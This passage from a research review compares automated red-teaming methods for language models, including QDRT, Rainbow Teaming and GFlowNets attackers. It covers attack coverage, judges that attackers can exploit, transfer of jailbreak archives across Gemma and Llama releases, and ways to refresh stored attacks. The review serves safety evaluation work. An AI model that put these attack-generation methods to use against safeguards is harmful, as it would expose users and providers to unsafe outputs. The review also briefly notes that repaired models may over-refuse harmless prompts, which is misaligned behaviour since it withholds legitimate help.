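| GEM, the trained attackers' starting model | 60%, 52.2 | 69%, 51.9 | 73%, 80.0 |
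| GEM, conditioned | 75%, 64.0 | 83%, 66.3 | 82%, 101.1 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

QDRT leads on every target, and its lead over each other method is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs per method and used a rank-sum test at the 5% level. If the test was two-sided, as is usual, a significant lead means that QDRT's runs scored higher in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings with the other method's runs.

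The order of the other methods is less certain, because the tests compare them only with QDRT. Averages can also change substantially between experiments. On Llama, GFlowNets' coverage fell from 81% in the 2025 version of the paper, which used three runs, to 74% in the revision, and its QD-score fell from 89.0 to 80.2. QDRT's scores changed by less than 1.5 points on all three targets.

Trained attackers do not always beat archive search. Rainbow Teaming covers more than REINFORCE on Gemma but less on Llama and Qwen. Ruby Teaming, which shows the attacker earlier winning prompts from a cell, matches REINFORCE's coverage on Llama, exceeds it by 24 points on Gemma and falls 14 points short on Qwen. On Gemma it also covers more than GFlowNets, though its QD-score is 2.2 points lower. The table also gives some independent evidence that Ruby Teaming's memory helps, since its coverage is 8 to 18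 points higher than Rainbow Teaming's.

REINFORCE ends with less coverage than the model it started from. The loss is 2 points on Llama, which may be chance, but 11 on Gemma and 5 on Qwen. Its QD-score still rises by 12 points on Llama and Gemma, because it finds more harmful responses in the cells it keeps. On Qwen the score rises by only 1.2, a small gain for the coverage lost. The narrowing fits the results of Tava. *Active Attacks* (2025), which compares trained attackers on four other small targets, likewise finds that its own method produces prompts from many categories while the other approaches struggle to.

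Conditioned fine-tuning covers slightly more of the grid than GFlowNets on all three targets, and on Qwen the two QD-scores are almost equal. Telling a model which cell to write for can therefore achieve as much coverage as reinforcement learning designed to preserve variety.

### Harmfulness within the filled cells

Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives each method's average score per filled cell. For example, Rainbow Teaming filled about 62 cells on Llama, so its average is 32.1 / 62, or about 0.52.

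| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Ruby Teaming | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| REINFORCE | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| GFlowNets | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| QDRT | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) argues that archive methods often struggle to find highly toxic attacks because they rely on how well a fixed model follows instructions. The averages on Llama and Gemma fit this claim. On Qwen, however, Rainbow Teaming has a higher average than REINFORCE or GFlowNets, so fixed weights do not always prevent strong attacks. Qwen may be easier to attack, since every method has its highest average there.

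These averages favour methods that fill only the easy cells. On Gemma, REINFORCE averages 0.72 over about 89 cells and QDRT 0.62 over about 151. If QDRT did equally well in the cells that REINFORCE filled, it would average about 0.49 in the other 62. A developer looking for gaps would rather have those weaker prompts than nothing, but many may not be successful attacks. QDRT's 98% coverage therefore does not mean the target failed in 98% of the grid.

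### Unequal starting points

The archive methods and the trained attackers started from different prompts. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from raw prompts in two public datasets. These prompts fill 11% to 13% of the grid. For the trained attackers, Wang and colleagues first improved the raw prompts with PAIR and filtered them, then fine-tuned a model on them. The improved prompts alone fill 32% to 37% of the grid, and the fine-tuned model fills 60% to 73%.

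On Llama, Rainbow Teaming finished with 40% coverage and a QD-score of 32.1. The trained attackers' initial fine-tuning data already had 37% coverage and a QD-score of 29.6. Much of the trained attackers' lead therefore existed before reinforcement learning began, and part of it came from PAIR, which does not update any weights.

Changes in coverage from each method's own starting point give a very different ranking:

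| Change in coverage, in points | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | +29 | +54 | +33 |
| Ruby Teaming | +47 | +70 | +41 |
| REINFORCE | −2 | −11 | −5 |
| GFlowNets | +14 | +6 | +7 |
| QDRT | +36 | +29 | +25 |

This ranking is unfair in the other direction. A search that begins with an almost empty grid can fill the easy cells first, while QDRT had only 27 to 40 points left to gain and gained nearly all of them. A better experiment would also give the improved prompts to the archive methods. That might not change the results much, because Samvelyan and colleagues succeeded in most cells without any outside prompts, though their attacker had 70 billion parameters.

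Wang and colleagues respond to concerns about fairness by saying that all methods use the same number of evaluations. QDRT therefore can't be winning merely by querying the target more often during its search. But using the same number of evaluations doesn't equalise the preparation beforehand or the attacker models. The Rainbow Teaming baseline is also another reconstruction of the original.

The counting method may also lower the archive methods' scores. Rainbow Teaming files each prompt, even a refused one, under the cell selected beforehand, so it should fill the grid by its own count. Coverage of 40% to 66% suggests that the judges moved many prompts to other cells, or that the search was too short to visit every cell.

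An archive holds only one prompt per cell, so it loses coverage when relabeling puts several prompts in the same cell and leaves others empty. If a full archive of 154 prompts were relabeled at random, about 63% of the cells would still contain a prompt. A trained attacker can write thousands of prompts, so a few wrong labels barely change its coverage. If the comparison counted only the finished archives, part of Rainbow Teaming's deficit comes from its having fewer prompts.

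The GFlowNets baseline may be weak too. Kwon and colleagues found that their own GFlowNets baseline produced only 17 unique attacks, while a more stable version produced 134 with a success rate of 92%. The usual training loss contains an estimate of the total reward over all possible prompts, and errors in that estimate can make the attacker collapse onto a few of them. The stable version compares two prompts at a time instead:

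$$\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1)}{\pi_\theta(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

With rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the total cancels out and the loss is zero when the attacker writes the first prompt three times as often as the second. QDRT's attackers also train with GFlowNets, so this change might improve them as well as the baseline, but nobody appears to have combined it with QDRT.

QDRT trained in about 48 hours, compared with about 112 for REINFORCE and GFlowNets. Its four attackers can train in parallel, which reduces training time but not the number of queries to the target.

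### The judge that defines the grid

QDRT's training rewards prompts for matching a cell, and the comparison then counts cells. GFlowNets and REINFORCE don't reward this match, so it would be surprising if QDRT didn't win on this measure. It remains unclear whether QDRT has learned to write different kinds of attack or just to get the desired labels from the particular models that assign them.

For the three larger targets, GPT-4.1 labelled the attack styles. To check whether the results depended on that choice of model, Wang and colleagues relabelled the styles with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was not used in training or in the main evaluation. They kept the prompts and toxicity scores the same and recalculated the QD-scores.

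| QD-score, original and relabelled | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 64.2, 55.4 | 63.9, 60.9 | 81.2, 74.3 |
| GFlowNets | 80.2, 71.7 | 77.0, 73.7 | 101.3, 91.8 |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96.2 | 93.9, 91.9 | 130.2, 117.4 |

If QDRT had mainly exploited quirks of GPT-4.1 as a judge, its score should drop more than the other methods' scores under a new judge. On Llama and Gemma it drops less, and QDRT's lead over GFlowNets grows slightly. On Qwen the lead shrinks from 28.9 points to 25.6. This is good evidence that QDRT's advantage in attack style is real.

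The scores fell by 2–14%, although the prompts were the same. Two judges evidently give different style labels often enough to change a QD-score by as much as the difference between some methods.

Wang and colleagues relabelled only the trained attackers, so the comparison with archive search remains unchecked. On Gemma, Ruby Teaming's QD-score would have to drop by about 19% to match REINFORCE's relabelled score, a larger drop than any trained attacker had on any target. Ruby Teaming trails GFlowNets by a much smaller margin, 2.2 points, which relabelling could easily reverse.

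The relabelling also left Llama Guard 3 to assign the risk categories and toxicity scores. That model supplied the rewards during training, so the attackers had more opportunity to exploit it than any other judge. Examples in the paper give some reason for concern. For each style, Wang and colleagues print QDRT's highest-scoring prompt with the beginning of the target's response. A response that opens as a business report on digital signatures scores 0.963, and one that opens with a family kitchen and burnt toast scores 0.958. The prompt filed under uncommon dialects is in garbled but otherwise standard English, and the target's reply, which gives friendly advice on improving a story, scores 0.905.

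Llama Guard seems to have given high scores to exchanges that many people would call harmless, though the printed responses break off after a few lines and harmful material may follow. The rambling prompts may be raising the scores, since several of them mix children with adult or criminal themes.

Kwon and colleagues report a related problem, that toxicity classifiers can give gibberish scores of 0.2 to 0.3 and attackers learn to exploit this. Filling all 154 cells of a grid with such gibberish would give 100% coverage and a QD-score between 31 and 46. The scores on Llama of Rainbow Teaming (32.1) and Ruby Teaming (45.5) both fall in that range. Gibberish would be hard to spread over every cell, but the calculation shows that a middling QD-score guarantees little. Kwon and colleagues address the problem by giving a prompt no reward if its least likely words are too improbable for a reference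 model. A filter like this might have removed some of the garbled prompts in QDRT's archive.

The choice of judge can also change what an attacker learns. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against Gemma3-4B with either Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard as the judge. In English, the attacker trained with Llama Guard succeeded less often than the one trained with Qwen3Guard but wrote more varied prompts, while in Turkish the reverse was true. Relabelling prompts with another judge after training cannot show what the attacker would have written if it had been trained with that judge.

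Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing different style categories could change the size of the cells and the absolute scores, and they leave a systematic test to future work. Merging overlapping styles, such as role play and hypothetical scenarios, would reduce QDRT's advantage if the other methods already fill one cell of each pair. A finer grid could increase it. Wang and colleagues also mention collecting human feedback to test the style judges. For now, the coverage figures describe how the judge models sort prompts, and people might sort them differently.

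### Transfer to larger models

Wang and colleagues also ran the prompts that each method had produced for Gemma-2-9B, without further search, on Gemma-2-27B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. QDRT's prompts had the best combination of coverage and QD-score on these models. Wang and colleagues report these results only as points on a chart.

The coverage half of this result is not very informative, because a prompt's style does not depend on the target and a prompt can fill a cell even when the new target refuses it. The QD-score is more informative because it depends on how harmful the new responses are. But QDRT has prompts in 98% of the cells, compared with 75% for GFlowNets and 58% for REINFORCE, so it could have the highest QD-score even if each of its prompts transferred no better than a rival's.

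For a developer with a whole collection to reuse, the total may matter most. If a larger model resists role play but not emotional manipulation, a collection with both is more likely to include an attack that works. Ozcam and colleagues offer the same explanation for their transfer test, which moved attackers trained on Gemma3-4B to Gemma3-12B. The English attacker kept its high success rate, while the Turkish one, whose prompts were more alike, lost much of its success. But the test compared only two attackers, which differed in language as well as variety, so the larger model's stronger Turkish could explain the result equally well.

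## What happens to stored attacks when the target changes

A target changes most directly when developers retrain it on the attacks that red-teaming has found. Samvelyan and colleagues tried this with Llama 2-chat 7B. They ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times, which produced 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total, and set three aside. They used Llama 2-chat 70B with a handcrafted system prompt to write safe refusals to the 1,200 prompts in the other 12, then fine-tuned the 7B model on these prompts and refusals.

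### Two success rates after one repair

| ASR | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the three held-out archives (GPT-4) | 92% | 0.3% |
| Same prompts (Llama Guard) | 95% | 0.7% |
| New search against the current target (GPT-4) | 92% | 39% |

After fine-tuning, only about one of the 300 held-out prompts still worked, but a new search of 2,000 iterations ended with successful attacks in about 39 of the 100 cells.

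The held-out rate measures how well the target learned to refuse attacks like those in its training data. The target had not seen the held-out prompts, but the same attacker wrote them with the same handcrafted examples, for the same 100 cells, and against the target as it was before tuning. The 39% reflects what the attacker can still find in a new search, with tens of thousands of new candidates and the tuned model's responses to guide it. A developer who only reran the held-out prompts would have thought the target was almost fully fixed.

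Neither figure measures how useful the old archives are as a starting point. Rainbow Teaming's safety runs normally begin without stored prompts. If the second search also began without them, the 39% reflects the method rather than any saved prompts.

The repair reduced the target's general ability only slightly. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 22.4% to 21.9%, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, went from 41.2% to 40.5%. Its helpfulness score from a reward model fell by half a point. But none of these tests measures how often the tuned model refuses harmless questions that are phrased like attacks. A model that had learned to refuse anything written in slang or as role play would also score close to zero on the held-out prompts.

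Samvelyan and colleagues also report that PAIR's success on the JailbreakBench behaviours fell from 14% to 0%, which suggests that the repair works against another attacker. The 14% appears to come from dividing the 14 jailbreaks in their earlier test by 100 behaviours. Those jailbreaks covered only 11 behaviours, so the drop may be slightly smaller than it appears.

They expect further rounds of search and fine-tuning to make the target even more robust, but they ran only one. The 39% could keep falling, or it could level off once the target has learned all it can from refusals to this attacker's prompts.

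### Which prompts carry over to another model

In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues ran finished archives on models that were not used in the search. They collected four responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if Llama Guard classified any of them as unsafe.

| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
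| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the prompts kept half the success rate they had against their original target. The plain average over the 16 pairings of an archive with a different model is 46%.

Whether the new target is easier or harder to attack matters more than the average success rate. Prompts built against the two Llama models succeeded 64% to 82% of the time on Mistral and Vicuna, which were easier to attack. Prompts built against Mistral and Vicuna succeeded only 1% to 16% of the time on the Llama models. Safety training makes a target harder to attack, so an archive will probably lose more than half of its attacks after the target is thoroughly retrained.

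An ordinary new release can leave more of the stored attacks working. Of the prompts built against Llama 2-chat, 57% worked on its successor, Llama 3-Instruct. Attacks can transfer poorly even between related models. Vicuna and Llama 2-chat both derive from the base version of Llama 2, but only 3% of the prompts built against Vicuna worked on Llama 2-chat.

Attack strategies stored as descriptions may transfer to new targets better than finished prompts, since AutoDAN-Turbo's frozen strategy library remained usable on every target tested. However, nobody appears to have transferred both a strategy library and a prompt archive between the same models.

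### Four generations of Gemma

In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's open models, released between 2024 and 2026. He used the search from his earlier study, in which a program assembles each attack from labelled parts, but took the requests from HarmBench. The grid had 288 cells for combinations of strategy, encoding and harm category. He ran the search three times on each model, evaluating 10,000 attacks per run. He then sent the attacks in every finished archive to the other three models. Llama 3.1 8B judged all the responses.

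New searches succeeded 59% of the time on Gemma 1, 46% on Gemma 2, 69% on Gemma 3 and 34% on Gemma 4. Safety therefore improved, got worse and improved again. For three of the models, the replayed attacks compare with the new searches as follows.

| ASR | Gemma 1 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search | 59% | 69% | 34% |
| Archives from the other generations | 49–52% | 44–46% | 14–18% |

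Testing with old archives gave a fair idea of Gemma 1's weakness, but it underestimated the attack success rate by about a third on Gemma 3 and about half on Gemma 4. Of the attacks evolved against Gemma 3, 69% worked on that model and only 14% worked on Gemma 4, so at most one in five of the working attacks still worked after the change.

Attacks from the Gemma 4 archives succeeded 34% of the time on Gemma 4 but about 46% on Gemma 3, so at least a tenth of them must have failed on the model they evolved against and worked on the older one. A developer who deletes every failed prompt would lose attacks that might work if a later release is weaker.

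On Gemma 3, archives from different generations mostly succeeded in the same cells. For any two archives, 66% to 75% of the cells where at least one succeeded were cells where both did. The weak points seem to depend on Gemma 3 rather than on the model the attacks came from.

The new searches also show which kinds of harm persisted. Success on misinformation requests rose from 29% on Gemma 2 to 99% on Gemma 3 and was still 77% on Gemma 4. Success on harassment requests fell to 2% by Gemma 4, and three other categories fell to zero. For cybercrime, the paper's results give 72% on Gemma 2 and 48% on Gemma 4, although its abstract gives a rate near 100% for every generation. The 48% averages three runs with rates of 3%, 50% and 92%, so a single run would not give a reliable estimate.

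#### How far the Gemma results can be trusted

Mitra did only three runs per model and did not correct his significance tests for multiple comparisons. He reports that the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is significant (p = 0.030) but the fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is not, which is odd because the fall is larger and its results varied less between runs. The spreads he reports are more informative than these tests. They are small enough that every Gemma 3 run must have scored above every Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 run, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to the random seeds.

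The cause of the differences between Gemma generations is less certain. The models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so Gemma 4's robustness may partly reflect its size. Mitra suggests that adding image input disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but he cannot rule out changes in the training data or methods.

The judge is another weakness. On 52 responses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama matched the judge's refusal labels 96% of the time, but it matched the harm labels barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.15). The small judge labeled all the copyright responses harmful, while the larger model labeled only half of them that way.

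The search added little to the success rate. Mitra also sent the HarmBench requests undisguised, and the evolved attacks succeeded only 7 to 14 percentage points more often. On Gemma 4, this means the plain requests succeeded about 20% to 27% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for attacks stored from other generations. The comparison is rough because the two sets may contain different proportions of each harm category, but there is no sign that the old disguises helped against Gemma 4.

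### How an outdated score misleads the search

An outdated score can keep a better attack out of the archive. If a stored prompt was recorded at 0.95 but would score only 0.05 against the current target, a new prompt that scores 0.4 still can't replace it. The same problem occurs in Rainbow Teaming, which compares new responses with stored ones. A mildly unsafe new response will lose to a very unsafe stored response that the current target would no longer write.

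In Rainbow Teaming, the old score also steers the search away from the cell, because the method favours cells with low fitness. At its usual temperature of 0.1, a cell recorded at 0.95 gets about one attempt for every 8,100 it would get if its true score of 0.05 were recorded, so the cells that most need new attacks would receive almost none.

Stored scores can also be too low. If a release like Gemma 3 makes the target weaker, a prompt recorded at 0.1 might now score 0.9, but a new prompt scoring 0.3 would replace it because the archive still lists it at 0.1.

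An archive like RainbowPlus's accepts any prompt that scores above 0.6, regardless of what else is in the cell, so outdated prompts don't block new ones. But the outdated prompts still count as successful attacks, and the search can still select them as parents.

A strategy library like AutoDAN-Turbo's finds strategies by comparing the target's response with stored responses from the old target. If a new target refuses in similar words, the library can keep retrieving a strategy because of its high recorded gain, even though it doesn't work on the new target. If the new target's refusals are worded differently, the lookup may fail.

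### Ways to refresh a store

*Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2024) tested some remedies on two simpler problems, finding the moving optimum of a mathematical function and landing a simulated spacecraft in changing wind. The task changed every ten iterations while MAP-Elites was running. The researchers measured the share of stored solutions that would keep a place in the archive if all of them were re-evaluated.

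| | Function: still valid | Function: evaluations | Lander: still valid | Lander: evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-scoring | 73% | 100 | 59% | 50 |
| Re-score everything after a change | 99% | 1,941 | 99% | 522 |
| Check the oldest solutions; after a change, re-score those about to be replaced | 87% | 315 | 74% | 142 |
| Re-score only those about to be replaced | 80% | 224 | 63% | 80 |

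The evaluation columns give the average number of evaluations needed to raise the valid share to 75% after a change, counting only the changes where the method reached that level. On the function, checking the oldest solutions reached it almost every time, with about a sixth as many evaluations as re-scoring everything. On the lander, it reached that level after only 47% of changes, compared with 99% for full re-scoring.

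These methods treat any difference between an old and a new score as a change in the task. That would not work for language models, whose responses to the same prompt vary. Gallotta and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot handle noisy scores. Developers who retrain their own model know when it changed, so they can skip the detection step. Someone testing a closed model through its provider may not know.

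No experiment appears to have compared such remedies for red-teaming a language model. The prompt counts below are estimates for a 100-prompt archive like Rainbow Teaming's, where a full search sends the target roughly 24,000 or 49,000 prompts, depending on the batch size.

| Remedy | Queries to the target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score every prompt | 100, or 400 with four responses each | Tested on the function and the lander |
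| Re-score an elite when a new prompt challenges it | At most 100 per update, if done once per elite | Tested on the same two tasks |
| Clear the archive and search again | 24,000 or 49,000 | Rainbow Teaming's second search, if it began empty |
| Discount old scores | None | Reasoning only |
| Reseed a new search with the old prompts | 100, plus the search | Reasoning only |

For an archive of this size, re-scoring everything is the obvious choice because it takes less than half a percent of the work of a full search, not counting the judge's calls. In Mitra's timings, replaying an archive took about eight minutes and running a search took four hours. Re-scoring an elite only when a new prompt challenges it would work badly with Rainbow Teaming's rule for choosing cells, although it seems to take just as little work, because the search would seldom visit a cell with an outdated high score.

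With a large archive, re-scoring a sample of prompts from each cell would be more sensible than re-scoring all of them. RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts against one target, and re-scoring them all on a new target would take about half as many queries as finding them did. Strategies in a library have no scores, so the attacker must first write prompts from them. Trying each of AutoDAN-Turbo's 73 strategies on ten requests would take 730 queries.

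Clearing the archive removes every outdated score, but it also removes the parent prompts that made the archive useful, including failed prompts that might work on the new target. Reseeding keeps the prompts and drops their scores, but it risks starting the new search from attacks the target has just learned to refuse. The similarity filter stops only close copies of those attacks. A developer could limit this risk by adding some newly written prompts to the seeds.

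Discounting is a blunt remedy for an archive. Halving a recorded 0.95 gives 0.475, which still blocks the new prompt at 0.4, and it also exposes good elites that the update did not affect. It suits a library like AutoRedTeamer's better, because every use of an attack brings new evidence anyway. The success rate after $n$ attempts could give less weight to older ones:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,n-i}\,u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,n-i}}$$

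Here $u_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. An attack with 80 successes spread evenly over 100 attempts, followed by 20 failures, has a plain success rate of 67%. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its weighted rate is about 29%, so the attack loses its place much sooner. However, the weighted rate is less stable when the target has not changed, because nearly two thirds of the weight falls on the last 20 attempts.

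### Evidence from several rounds

No published experiment appears to compare an archive or a strategy library with a trained attacker over three or more rounds of retraining the target. The closest is MART, in which a prompting attacker with fixed weights did worse than the trained ones, but that attacker had no organised store of attacks. Other studies, such as the comparison by Wang and colleagues for QDRT, run search-based and trained attackers against the same targets but do not retrain the targets between rounds.

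Some stores of attacks have been used over several rounds without a trained opponent. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) evolves a pool of strategies for attacking AI search agents over three rounds, while the defender accumulates knowledge of earlier attacks. It reports that the evolved strategies transfer between defenders from different rounds. A survey, *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), describes two similar systems. DARWIN keeps an evolving pool of jailbreak strategies, and EvoSafety stores both attack skills and defences outside the protected model, so the model does not need repeated retraining.

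Trained attackers have a longer record against changing targets. In the experiment by Tava, the attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, even though the defender was also training. The attacker also moved to a different kind of attack, although the overall variety of its attacks shrank. Requests to put the content in another form, such as a summary or a translation, fell from 53% of successes to 16%, while hypothetical framing rose from 14% to 63%. These labels came from an automatic comparison with seven short descriptions, and no person checked them.

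Success rate alone can overstate an attacker's improvement over several rounds. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender for three rounds, and the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%. But its successes became less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.8 to 2.4 out of 5. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test that grades how useful a harmful response would be, also fell from 0.47 to 0.22. A measure of freshness that counts every unsafe response equally would not show this decline.

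Attackers trained against a changing target also seem to do better against targets they haven't seen in training. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attackers trained without updating the defender did worse against other defenders. *Active Attacks*, which periodically retrains the target for safety, claims a relative gain in success of more than 400 times over other trained attackers, against models defended with other methods' attacks. For a gain that large, the rival method must have succeeded at most 0.25% of the time.

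*FORK* (2026) offers a good design for the missing comparison. It alternately updates an attacker and a guardrail, four times each, then tests every version of one against every version of the other. The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The newest attacker was not always the strongest, since the guardrail's third update was most vulnerable to the attacker's second version, even though a third already existed. This is a reason to keep old attackers as well as old prompts, though the test used the same 65 cases as the training.

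A comparison between an archive and a trained attacker would also have to specify whose attacks the target is retrained on. If developers retrain it only on the archive's prompts, the archive is at a disadvantage in the next round because the target has seen few of the trained attacker's prompts. Developers could instead retrain a separate copy of the target against each attacker, then test every version of both attackers on every version of both copies. Sorting the new successful attacks into one grid would measure coverage, and comparing them with each attacker's earlier successes would measure freshness.
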